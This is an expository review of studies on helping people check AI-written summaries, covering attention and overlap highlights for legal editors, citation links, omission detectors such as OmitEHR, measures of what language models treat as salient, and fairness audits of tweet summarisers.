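The program was a pointer-generator network, an abstractive summariser that can write a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the source. It was trained on 800,000 cases that editors had summarised. In a blind test, editors judged 75% of its summaries publishable with minor edits, compared with 88% of those that other editors had written from scratch (each figure is uncertain by ten percentage points). The company kept a human reviewer for every case.

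Norkute and colleagues made *attention highlights* from the network's own attention weights. If $a_{tj}$ is the weight on source word $j$ when the network wrote word $t$ of a summary of $T$ words, then, leaving out some smoothing over neighbouring words, the shade of blue is

$$h_j = \frac{\bar a_j - \min_k \bar a_k}{\max_k \bar a_k - \min_k \bar a_k}, \qquad \bar a_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{tj}.$$

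The darkest word in a case always scores 1 and the palest 0, so every case has a dark blue passage, even if its summary is bad. Averaging the scores over the summary also hides which phrase in the summary a passage relates to.

The other kind, *overlap highlights*, came from a separate formula that didn't use the network. The formula compared the finished summary with the case and marked the sentences that best matched the summary's pairs of adjacent words, all in the same shade. It would work equally well on a summary written by a person.

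### How long the reviews took

Both editors had used the editorial tool for more than ten years and the program's drafts for about six months. In the first round, each reviewed 11 cases with attention highlights and 11 without. Editor 1 started with the highlighted cases and editor 2 with the plain ones. In this crossover design, each case was highlighted for one editor and plain for the other, so every case was timed in both conditions and neither editor saw a case twice. Getting faster with practice would favour the highlights for editor 2 and count against them for editor 1.

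Three weeks later, they reviewed 22 new cases to compare overlap highlights with none. A web page timed each review from the moment the case appeared until the editor submitted the summary. The editors knew that the page recorded diagnostic data, but not that it timed them. These are the median times in seconds:

| | Editor 1 | Editor 2 | All 22 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, attention highlights | 73.3 | 83.5 | 82.9 |
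| Round 1, no highlights | 131.7 | 170.7 | 148.0 |
| Round 2, overlap highlights | 117.0 | 129.5 | 117.9 |
| Round 2, no highlights | 72.2 | 128.0 | 119.5 |

With attention highlights, the median saving per case was 37%, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0018). Overlap highlights made no significant difference.

Each of these savings compares one editor's time with the other's on the same case. Editor 2 was slower in general, but this can't explain the result, because both editors were faster with attention highlights. The p-value is calculated over cases, not editors, so it suggests that these two editors would also be faster on other cases of this kind but provides very little evidence about a third editor.

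Editor 1's median time without highlights fell from 131.7 seconds in the first round to 72.2 in the second, slightly less than the same editor had needed with attention highlights. The second round's cases were about a page and a half shorter on average, which is far too little to explain the drop. They may also have been easier, or the editor may have got used to the test. This editor's time fell as much between rounds as it had with highlights, so comparing attention highlights in one round directly with overlap highlights in the other would be a mistake.

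The first round's cases averaged about 16 pages, so the editors spent roughly nine seconds a page without highlights and five with them. Both times are too short to read a page of a lawsuit in full, so the editors were skimming in both conditions. The attention highlights presumably helped them decide where to slow down.

### What the editors read into the blue

Both editors strongly preferred the attention highlights. The darkest passages mostly confirmed what the summary said, but the faint ones often contained details it had left out, which the editors sometimes added. One editor recalled a draft that wrongly described an insurance case as a car accident. The highlighted passages were still mostly relevant and helped the editor notice and correct the mistake. Overlap highlights are much less likely to suggest a missing detail, because they mark text that resembles the summary.

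The attention highlights also made editors trust the program more. Pale blue highlighting throughout a case gave the impression that the program "did look at whole case", which made its mistakes seem more forgivable. One editor, who had seen no injuries highlighted, was confident that "if injuries were there they'd been caught by light blue".

That confidence was misplaced, because the network had attention values only for the first 4,800 tokens of a case, and Norkute and colleagues set the score of everything after that to zero. At 250 to 300 words a page, 4,800 tokens is about 16 to 19 pages. That would cover most of an average case in the study, but less than a fifth of a 100-page one. The allegations usually come early, so the limit is reasonable for writing summaries. But page 40 of a long case has no highlights because the program never processed it.

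Even within the first 4,800 tokens, the highlights are a poor check on omissions because they come from the same network as the summary. If the network gave little weight to a passage about injuries, it may well have both omitted the injuries from the summary and left the passage unhighlighted.

Norkute and colleagues think trust was probably one reason for the difference in speed. The editors felt they had to check both the highlighting and the summary when they used overlap highlights, but not when they used attention highlights. If this is right, they saved part of the time by checking less, which could do a lot of harm when the summary is wrong.

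We can't tell from the study which happened, because nobody measured the quality of the edited summaries or counted the errors left in them. An editor who took half the time would have produced the same figures whether they found every mistake or approved every mistake. The results cover only speed and trust, and the evidence on trust is thin. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) cites the study as showing that highlighting "significantly improved user trust", but Norkute and colleagues had too few survey responses for a meaningful analysis.

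Norkute and colleagues also conclude that an explanation should represent the model's decision making as closely as possible. The experiment doesn't support this, because the two kinds of highlights differed in other ways. The attention highlights came in many shades and covered much of the case, while the overlap highlights came in one shade and marked a few sentences, often not quite the right ones. Overlap highlights in several shades might have done just as well. It is also doubtful that attention weights are a faithful explanation. Norkute and colleagues offer another reason, that the attention highlights matched the way editors already scan a case. This seems more likely to me than closeness to the model, and it would mean the highlights were useful because they were plausible.

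### The same highlights with 206 law students

Norkute co-authored a much larger follow-up, in which students from nine US law schools read three legal complaints and answered questions about them. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, report that highlights alone cut the time students took by 30% without lowering any of their measures of quality. Summaries alone changed neither speed nor quality. Summaries and highlights together saved time, but less than highlights alone.

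The gain in speed was therefore not limited to two editors. But the highlights worked best for students who had no summary to check, so much of the highlights' value may come from guiding readers through a long document, whether or not they explain anything.

*Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same experiment, looked at how the students read. Each second, a program recorded which lines were on the screen. Students with a summary and highlights divided their time between the parts of a complaint in almost the same way as students with only a summary, so there was no sign that they skipped the unhighlighted parts. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a bad summary, because editors had already judged all the summaries acceptable.

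### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more easily when they can see exactly how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that added up dollar amounts for features, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some people saw this formula and others saw only the predicted price, which was the same for both groups.

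People who saw a formula with two features became better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely on ordinary flats, where doing so would have helped them.

The crucial case was an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first experiment, people who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who didn't. The second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, except among people who were told that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

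Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the figures in the formula distracted people from how unusual the flat was. The explanation was perfectly faithful because it was the model itself, so faithfulness alone does not protect people from misplaced trust. Estimating flat prices is very unlike editing legal summaries, and experts may behave differently. Still, the third experiment suggests that an editor could try noting the main allegations before looking at the program's draft.

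The formula was useful to the researchers, though. They read it, saw that extra bathrooms would raise the price too much, and designed the trap around that weakness.

### Links that lead to a contradiction

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested whether people could cope with errors in summaries. They used GPT-4 to summarise medical notes, split each summary into short claims and link the claims to passages in the note. Pointing at a claim highlights the linked passage. A claim with no basis in the note either has no link or links to a related passage that may contradict it.

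Twenty people each answered four questions about summaries containing real GPT-4 errors, two with the links and two without. Each question had five options, and an answer counted as right only if the reader chose all the correct options and no others. Readers got 28 of 40 answers right (70%) with links and 5 of 40 (12.5%) without them. The links also reduced the average time from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. On summaries that doctors had checked and corrected, accuracy was 90% with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

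The readers were usually wrong without links, but their confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Asking users how confident they are is therefore a poor way to test an explanation.

A separate prompt created these links after GPT-4 had written the summary, so they don't explain how it wrote it. Doctors checked 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. The questions were deliberately tricky and the notes short, typically about 300 words, so the benefit could be smaller for a long lawsuit with a mostly correct summary.

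Highlights had the opposite effect on error detection in a question-answering experiment. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models repeat a question with the key facts marked and then mark the same facts in the answer. They asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, with at most two minutes per answer.

| | With highlights | Without |
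|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers recognised as right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

With highlights, the students were faster and accepted more answers of both kinds. On wrong answers, they did little better than someone tossing a coin. If a share $p$ of a model's answers is right, highlights increase the number of correct judgements only when

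$$84.5\,p + 54.8\,(1-p) > 78.8\,p + 72.2\,(1-p),$$

that is, when $p$ is above about 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues expect an overall gain in practice for this reason, since models are usually right. But that calculation counts a wrongly rejected answer as just as bad as an accepted mistake, and in law or medicine the accepted mistake may be much worse.

The two experiments probably had different results because the errors were in different places. In the medical summaries, a claim contradicted the note, and the link put the two side by side. An answer to an arithmetic question can copy every number correctly and still get the calculation wrong. Matching colours then confirm that the numbers are right but draw attention away from the calculation. The same could happen with a summary that joins two correctly linked facts with a false "because".

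Word overlap can also expose errors if a tool marks the words that do not match. *SUMMVIS* (Vig, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for developers that shows names in red if they occur in the summary but not in the source. In its worked example, three of four summarisers had invented a person's name. The human reference summary also contained a name that was missing from the article, which suggests that the summarisers may have learned from such summaries to add names. No experiment has shown how many errors developers find with the tool.

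### Counting the errors people catch

Two studies from 2026 measured accuracy as well as time. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues gave 12 people answers that GPT-5 had written from documents about a fictional company. Many of the answers contained a planted claim that the documents contradicted or didn't support. Each person read 80 answers, 20 with each of four displays, and took a three-question quiz on each answer. They could open the documents at any time.

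| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

All three kinds of warning helped. Adding written explanations brought no further measured gain, but people tended to rank that display as the most useful. With explanations, they opened the documents about 9 times per 20 answers, compared with 12 with colours alone. That difference is only weak evidence, but it fits some people's comments that the explanations saved effort or could replace the documents. People took about 11% longer with separate colours than with one.

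The warnings were unusually accurate, perhaps because GPT-5 had also written the material. It flagged all 104 planted errors and wrongly flagged only 19 of 501 sound sentences. In a final test, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on half the answers. Accuracy was 78.6% on those and 90.0% on the others. Part of the gap may come from differences between the questions, but it suggests that bad warnings make people less accurate even after they have been told that warnings can be wrong.

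The other study is closer to the editors' work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built for a Los Angeles court that receives up to 30,000 requests a year to rule against people who have not responded to a debt claim. Court lawyers have about four minutes to check each file against more than a dozen requirements. The assistant first copies relevant quotations from the file, discards any that don't match the file word for word, apart from small scanning differences, and then writes a recommendation that cites the rest.

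Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster on the average requirement and 6.0% more accurate, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. The study also separates defects caught from false alarms:

| Type of defect | Cases with it | Caught without / with assistant | Sound cases wrongly rejected, without / with |
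|---|---|---|---|
| Should block the judgment | 11 | 8 / 9 | 18% / 9% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 11 / 17 | 7% / 9% |
| Needs an amended complaint | 44 | 38 / 39 | 31% / 18% |

Claims for more money than the original complaint had requested were the only type of defect that the students caught much more often with the assistant. Elsewhere, it mainly helped them avoid rejecting sound cases. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this difference, and the table is only a rough guide because there were so few defects.

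When the assistant was wrong, the students usually overruled it, but they did somewhat worse on those cases than students who hadn't seen its advice. The Thomson Reuters study had no way to detect this kind of misplaced trust. Among these students, the benefit of good advice outweighed the harm from misplaced trust.

The experiment doesn't show how much the quotations contributed, because no group received the recommendations without them. The rules may also have favoured the assistant slightly. Any requirement a student had not reached after ten minutes counted as satisfied, so slower reviewers could miss defects by running out of time.

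None of these studies measured whether people notice what a summary leaves out. Farzi and colleagues designed a prototype to help people notice such omissions. It uses a language model to list the facts in a witness's sworn testimony, marks those missing from a summary, and flags weak citations. In one example, the summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million, but the cited testimony supports only the amount, not the words "life insurance". Farzi and colleagues have not yet tested the prototype with lawyers. Such a test should include facts missing from the list, because a lawyer who trusts the list could make the same mistake as the editor who looked for injuries in light blue.

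## Working out from its behaviour what a language model treats as important

To notice that a summary has left out something important, a reader or program needs some idea of what is important. A language model doesn't provide a list of sentence scores that would show this. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) inferred what 13 models treated as important from what the models kept as their summaries got shorter. The models' answers when asked what was important were a poor guide to what they kept.

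### Shrinking the summary

In this method, a model summarises the same document in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. As the limit shrinks, the model should drop the least important content first, so whatever remains in the ten-word summary counts as the most salient.

Trienes and colleagues tracked this content with questions that most documents of one kind answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" GPT-4o proposed the questions after reading summaries of various lengths, and a program grouped those that asked for the same thing. Llama 3.1 8B then answered each question from the full document and split the answer into single claims. Another model, MiniCheck, judged which of these claims each summary supported. The answerability of question $t$ from summary $s$ is the share of claims supported:

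$$\text{answerability}(t,s) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_t} \text{supported}(c,s)}{|C_t|},$$

where $C_t$ is the set of claims in the full answer, and $\text{supported}(c,s)$ is 1 if the summary supports claim $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging over all the documents that answer the question gives one number per question and length.

One of the clinical trials in the data tested a diabetes drug called DBPR108. Take the question "How were the participants or subjects of the study selected and divided?" The full answer contains roughly ten claims. The trial took place at several centres, was randomised, was double-blind and was in phase 3. The patients had type 2 diabetes. Some received DBPR108, some received another drug, sitagliptin, and some received a placebo. There were 766 patients, in groups of 462, 152 and 152. With invented summaries, the calculation goes like this:

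| Limit | Summary | Claims supported | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | A trial compared DBPR108 with sitagliptin in type 2 diabetes. | 3 | 0.3 |
| 20 words | In a randomised trial, 766 patients with type 2 diabetes received DBPR108, sitagliptin or a placebo. | 6 | 0.6 |
| 50 words | As above, adding that the trial was double-blind and in phase 3 | 8 | 0.8 |

Across the real trials, even 10-word summaries usually covered the focus of the study and the condition being treated. Study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the documents reported adverse effects, but summaries of those documents covered them fairly consistently, so the models weren't simply keeping whatever is common in trial reports.

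### How stable the priorities were

The 13 models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o. They summarised 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. Trienes and colleagues chose these kinds of text because summaries of them are rare, so the models had probably not learned from many examples. Each model wrote five summaries of each document at each length.

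Eighteen experts, including three physicians for the trials, rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5. The models rated the same questions five times each. The table gives rank correlations, where "behaviour" means answerability at 200 words. The averages include models not shown in the table.

| | Random choice | OLMo | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
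| Behaviour, one run with another | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Own ratings, one run with another | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Own ratings with behaviour | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Own ratings with experts | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Behaviour with experts | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Summaries made by random selection reached 0.92, so the 0.98 in the first row is less impressive than it looks. Averaging over a hundred or more documents removes most of the chance variation, and some questions are presumably easier to answer from any random piece of text. A stricter test is whether two runs kept the same individual claims. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between runs of the same model was about 0.80 for the trials and 0.75 for the other texts. So a model's general priorities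 were very stable, but a second summary of the same document could still add or drop particular facts.

### What models report about their own priorities

On average, the models' ratings correlated with their behaviour at only 0.33, and the best model reached 0.56. Unstable ratings explain part of this weak correlation. If two measures have reliabilities of $r_1$ and $r_2$, noise limits the correlation between them to about $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$. For GPT-4o, that limit is $\sqrt{0.76 \times 0.98}$, or 0.86, but the observed correlation was 0.50, so noise alone can't explain the mismatch between its ratings and its behaviour.

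Some of the questions about clinical trials show what the mismatch looks like. All the scores here are on the five-point scale:

| Question | Behaviour | Models' own rating | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| What significant statistical results are reported? | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| How were the participants selected and divided? | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| What implications or recommendations did the study suggest? | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
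| What was the study's main outcome? | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The physicians wanted the statistical results more than almost anything else. The model also rated these results highly, and its stated reason was that they are essential for judging whether findings are valid, but the summaries tended to leave them out. The summaries kept the study's recommendations, which one physician thought readers should work out for themselves.

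The measure may exaggerate the mismatch for statistical results. An abstract can report a dozen figures, and a summary that gives only the main one supports few of the claims in the full answer, even if a physician wants only that figure.

Still, GPT-4o's ratings matched the experts' views about as well as they matched its own summaries. When someone asks a model why its summary included something, they may therefore get a plausible explanation that reflects what people consider important but is not faithful to what the model did. This evidence is indirect, since Trienes and colleagues asked about importance in general and not about a particular summary, but it fits the poor results that Rezaee and colleagues got when they asked Llama which facts it had used. A user who wants to know a model's priorities will learn more by requesting the summary at several lengths, or by deleting source sentences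 and seeing how the summary changes.

### Disagreement among the experts

The correlation between behaviour and expert ratings, 0.24, was barely above the 0.22 for random selection. It would be easy to conclude that models have no idea what experts want, but the experts often disagreed with one another:

| Texts | Experts with each other | Behaviour with experts | Random choice with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
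| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Computational linguistics | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

In astrophysics, the models' behaviour matched the experts slightly better than the experts matched each other, so a low correlation there does not count against the models. On meetings, where the experts agreed most, the stronger models scored 0.51 to 0.59, well above the average in the table. The trials are the most worrying case, because the three physicians agreed moderately well but the models' summaries followed their priorities no better than random selection did. This is a rough estimate, though, since it is based on only 21 questions and three physicians.

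Trienes and colleagues also warn that the ratings show what people think is important, which may differ from what they would put in a summary. For example, an expert might rate a study's limitations 4 for importance but still leave them out of a summary for lack of space.

### Later models

Newer systems have replaced all 13 models in the original study. The stronger models in that study gave steadier ratings that were closer to their behaviour, so the gap between ratings and behaviour may have narrowed. Nobody seems to have repeated that comparison on 2026 models, but several studies have tested other parts of the result.

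In *What Matters to an LLM?*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models, the newest from 2025, each write ten summaries of every text, from 10 to 100 words long. They scored each word by the share of a model's ten summaries that contained it. The models' scores were most similar to each other, less similar to human reference summaries, and least similar to word frequency, TextRank or a preference for opening words. Models from the same family tended to agree most, which Trienes and colleagues had not found consistently.

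Zhou and colleagues also predicted the scores from the models' internal vectors for the source text, most accurately in the middle and later layers. The same procedure was clearly less accurate on networks with random weights, the control that Méloux and colleagues recommend. The models therefore represent something related to importance as they process the text. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether altering these vectors changes the summaries, so it is unclear whether the models use this information to generate them.

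Models compare more favourably with people in a study from Glasp, which runs a platform where readers highlight web pages. In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked models to rank the sentences of 120 documents by importance and kept the top fifth. GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the sentences that many readers had highlighted, against 19.9% of unhighlighted sentences of similar length and position. With the same adjustment for length and position, they compared the models with a single human reader on the 92 documents where this was possible. The reader's advantage over chance was 0.182, GPT-5.4's was 0.184 and Claude Opus 5's was 0.230. A word-counting method from 1958 scored 0.088 on all 120 documents.

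Nakayashiki and Watanabe acknowledge that this seems to contradict Trienes and colleagues, but they don't resolve the conflict. It may arise partly because the two studies compared different things. Ranking sentences on request is more like the models' own ratings than their summaries, and the ratings had matched experts better than the summaries did, at least for the stronger models. A good ranking doesn't show that the model would follow it when writing a summary. The rankings also depended on how the question was worded. Asking which sentences a typical reader would highlight gave an advantage of only 0.074, compared with 0.158 for asking which were important to keep.

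*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' summaries of 150 novels with Wikipedia's plot summaries by matching each summary sentence to the chapters it described. On average, Wikipedia's summaries skipped 22% of chapters, compared with 17% for GPT 5.4, 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% for the smallest Qwen model. The models' averages include summaries they wrote from the title alone. GPT 5.4's summaries were also longer than Wikipedia's, which makes it easier to cover more chapters. Most models gave more weight to the ending than the human writers did, especially when the models had the full text.

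Survival in short texts can also mislead. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, applied the shrinking method to eight models' answers on contested political and social questions. They called an argument "core" if a model asserted it in at least half of its answers at every limit from 50 to 200 words. Every model gave priority to arguments classed as libertarian or left-wing, according to a score based on how well arguments survived the limits. But the more a model's answers varied from run to run, the fewer core arguments it had (a correlation of −0.85). They therefore read the number of core arguments as a measure of how consistent a model is, rather than how selective it is.

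### Counting how many summaries use a clause

All these methods measure what one model keeps. Judging whether an omission matters requires a standard that doesn't depend on the summariser being tested. A single human summary is a weak standard, as the trouble with oracle labels suggests. An older idea is to prioritise content that several people's summaries share. *Not Worth Mentioning?* (Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine, 2026) traces this idea to work by Nenkova and Passonneau in 2004.

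Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026), in *The Sum of All Summaries*, turned this into a method called PropAlign, published in October 2026. It divides a document into propositions, which are roughly clauses, and counts how many of five summaries each one contributes to:

$$g(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}[\,u \text{ contributes to summary } k\,].$$

A proposition's score is the number of the five summaries that draw on it, from 0 to 5. A summary can draw on a proposition without repeating it exactly. In a podcast about a New Year procession in Bangladesh, for example, two presenters introduce themselves as editors at Global Voices, and a summary that mentions "editors of Global Voices" draws on both introductions.

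The test documents cover 16 kinds of English text, from courtroom transcripts to travel guides. Ai and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to find the salient propositions. They asked the model directly for the propositions that best describe the document, and separately showed it each summary and asked which propositions had contributed to it. They counted a proposition as salient if human annotators had matched it to at least one summary. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 1.

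| Task | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the salient propositions | 0.264 | 0.426 | 0.159 |
| The same, with one worked example | 0.495 | 0.517 | 0.388 |
| Match propositions to summaries | 0.637 | 0.687 | 0.580 |
| The same, with one worked example | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.608 |

Two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.703, so Claude, when given an example, did about as well as a person at this version of the task. Without an example, GPT and Claude agreed with each other much more when they matched propositions to a summary (0.716) than when they judged importance directly (0.464).

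The comparison is somewhat unfair to direct questions, since the correct answers come from summaries that are supplied only in the second task. Ai and colleagues reply that a direct question has no clear standard, which is why models disagree. That's true, but GPT scored low on the first task because it listed far too few propositions, not because it picked the wrong ones. About 74% of its choices were salient, but it found only 16% of the salient propositions. Asking for the propositions that "best describe" a document is hardly a request for everything that any of five people might mention.

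On the full scale from 0 to 5, Claude's scores were off by an average of 0.45 points when it was given an example, while two people's scores differed by an average of 0.33. Qwen sometimes reached the right total by matching a proposition to the wrong summaries.

A graded score could help separate omissions that are probably mistakes, such as a proposition that all five summaries use, from matters of taste, such as one that a single writer mentioned. It requires five summaries of each document, and for the 211 documents that Ai and colleagues set aside for training future models, language models wrote four of the five. A detector trained on those summaries would partly learn what language models treat as important and could overlook what they habitually omit.

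### Finding what a hospital summary left out

Hospitals already have many human-written summaries because doctors write a short account of each patient's stay at discharge. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used thousands of these to train a detector for omissions in summaries written by language models. They cite a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements.

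OmitEHR, published in November 2026, counts a sentence as omitted if it belongs in the summary but the summary doesn't cover it. To learn which sentences belong, the researchers had GPT-5-mini compare 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 hospital stays with the doctors' summaries. It labelled 5.9% of the sentences as directly included, 30.5% as indirectly related and 63.5% as not related. A smaller neural network then learned to predict these labels from the notes alone.

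For a new patient, the network ranks all the sentences in the notes. A language model checks whether the new summary covers the top $K$ of them, and the program flags the rest:

$$\mathcal{O}(\hat B) = \text{Top}_K(S) \cap \{\, s \in S : \text{coverage}(s, \hat B) = 0 \,\},$$

where $S$ is the set of sentences in the notes, $\hat B$ is the summary under test, and a coverage of 0 means that the summary doesn't reflect the sentence even indirectly. Lin and colleagues set $K$ to 100. Because the expensive check applies to a fixed number of sentences, its cost doesn't grow with every sentence in the record.

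They tested the ranking on 750 of the 5,000 stays, which they had held back from training. For the second column of the table, they retrained the logistic regression and the network on direct inclusion alone. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is guessing:

| How sentences were ranked | Direct or indirect inclusion | Direct inclusion only |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition in other notes | 0.506 | – |
| Position | 0.537 | 0.589 |
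| Length | 0.593 | – |
| Word weights (logistic regression) | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.806 | 0.749 |
| Trained network, each sentence alone | 0.825 | 0.882 |
| Trained network, whole hospital stay | 0.828 | 0.886 |

Position, which is useful in news, was almost useless here. The logistic regression did surprisingly well for a model that only adds up a weight for each word, and its rule is readable in the same way as Edmundson's. It beat the language model acting as judge on direct inclusion. The trained network improved very little when it could see the whole stay.

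The trained network's lead over the judge in the first column may not be real. The network's training labels and the test labels both came from GPT-5-mini, which agreed with two clinicians on 71% and 69% of sentences, while the clinicians agreed with each other on 81%. On 300 sentences labelled by the clinicians, the judge scored 0.857 and the trained network 0.820, a difference that could be due to chance. For direct inclusion, the network also scored higher than the judge against the clinicians' labels, though the difference was statistically significant on only one of the two measures.

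A blinded review provides better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised 25 hospital stays, and two clinicians checked the ten highest-ranked candidates per stay from OmitEHR and ten from a version that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance.

| Candidates confirmed as meaningful omissions | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 141 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
| By both clinicians | 71 of 250 | 17 of 250 |
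| Stays with at least one confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The two versions were about equally good at finding one omission per summary, and OmitEHR's advantage came from the candidates further down its list. Even so, both clinicians rejected 109 of its 250 candidates. When they gave the same reason, it was usually that the fact wasn't important enough, and only occasionally that the summary already covered it. Judging a fact's importance is evidently still harder than checking whether the summary covers it.

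The clinicians saw a language model's short explanation beside each candidate, which may have made some omissions seem more important. The study also had no decoys, such as trivial facts, to test how readily the clinicians would confirm whatever the program showed them.

Nobody read the full records to count the omissions that OmitEHR missed. In the larger test, its top 100 sentences included only 52% of the sentences with any relation to the doctor's summary. The version trained only on direct inclusion had a narrower target and did better, placing 78.5% of the directly included sentences in its top 100. A fact outside the top 100 can't be flagged unless another sentence reports it, so a doctor who sees an empty list can't conclude that the summary is complete.

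Like oracle labels, the detector uses past summaries as its standard, although it compares meaning rather than words. If doctors at this hospital have habitually left out some kind of important fact, the network will have learned to rank it low, and OmitEHR won't flag it when a language model leaves it out too.

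## Audits of whose words and which facts a summary keeps

A summariser's habitual omissions may harm some people more than others. An auditor can look for such a pattern by comparing many summaries with their source texts.

### Counting whose tweets survive

In *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018), Dash, Shandilya and colleagues ran eight extractive summarisers on three collections of tweets. The first held 4,037 tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, 62% of them by women. The second held 2,120 tweets about the 2016 US presidential election, 62% of them pro-Republican, 31% pro-Democratic and 7% neutral. The third held 488 tweets with the hashtag #MeToo, 56% of them by women. Every summary consisted of 50 tweets selected from the collection, so anyone could count how many came from each group.

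The groups' tweets were equally good by two rough measures of textual quality, but they covered different things. Women mentioned heart palpitations and shortness of breath after taking Claritin, and men did not. A summary with too few tweets by women could therefore omit a side effect.

Dash and colleagues considered three standards of fairness. Equal representation gives every group the same number of tweets. Proportional representation keeps the shares found in the source. The loosest standard comes from US employment practice and compares selection rates. If group $g$ has $n_g$ tweets in the source and $s_g$ in the summary, the group suffers "adverse impact" when

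$$\frac{s_g / n_g}{\max_h\, (s_h / n_h)} < 0.8 .$$

From the Claritin tweets, the summariser LexRank picked 34 of the 2,505 by women (1.36%) and 16 of the 1,532 by men (1.04%). The men's rate was 0.77 times the women's, which is low enough to count as adverse impact on men. ClusterRank picked one fewer tweet by women (33) and one more by men (17). Its ratio was 0.84, which does not count as adverse impact.

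| Summariser | Claritin: by women | #MeToo: by women | Election: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional share of 50 | 31.0 | 28.2 | 3.6 |
| ClusterRank | 33 | 24 | 3 |
| DSDR | 31 | 32 | 3 |
| LexRank | 34 | 34 | 3 |
| LSA | 35 | 20 | 6 |
| Luhn's word counts | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| SumBasic | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| SummaRuNNer, recurrent | 33 | 23 | 1 |
| SummaRuNNer, convolutional | 30 | 23 | 1 |

Four of the eight summarisers failed the 80% rule on Claritin and seven failed it on #MeToo. But 50 tweets drawn at random from the Claritin collection would also fail nearly half the time, because the number written by men would vary around 19 with a standard deviation of 3.4. The Claritin counts are therefore no evidence that the summarisers systematically favour men or women. The #MeToo results are more suggestive, although LSA favoured women in one collection and men in the other. Dash and colleagues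 also found that the same summariser could give men and women quite different shares at different summary lengths.

None of this helps someone whose view is missing from the one summary that people read. SumBasic left out all 153 neutral election tweets, and it makes no difference to the people who wrote them whether the next summary would have included some.

### Quotas as a repair

The main remedy that Dash and colleagues propose, FairSumm, sets a quota $c_g$ for each group and looks for the best summary $S$ within the quotas:

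$$\max_S \;\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in V} \text{sim}(i,j) + \lambda_2 \sum_{k} \sqrt{\sum_{j \in P_k \cap S} r_j} \qquad \text{with } |S \cap Z_g| \le c_g \text{ for every } g.$$

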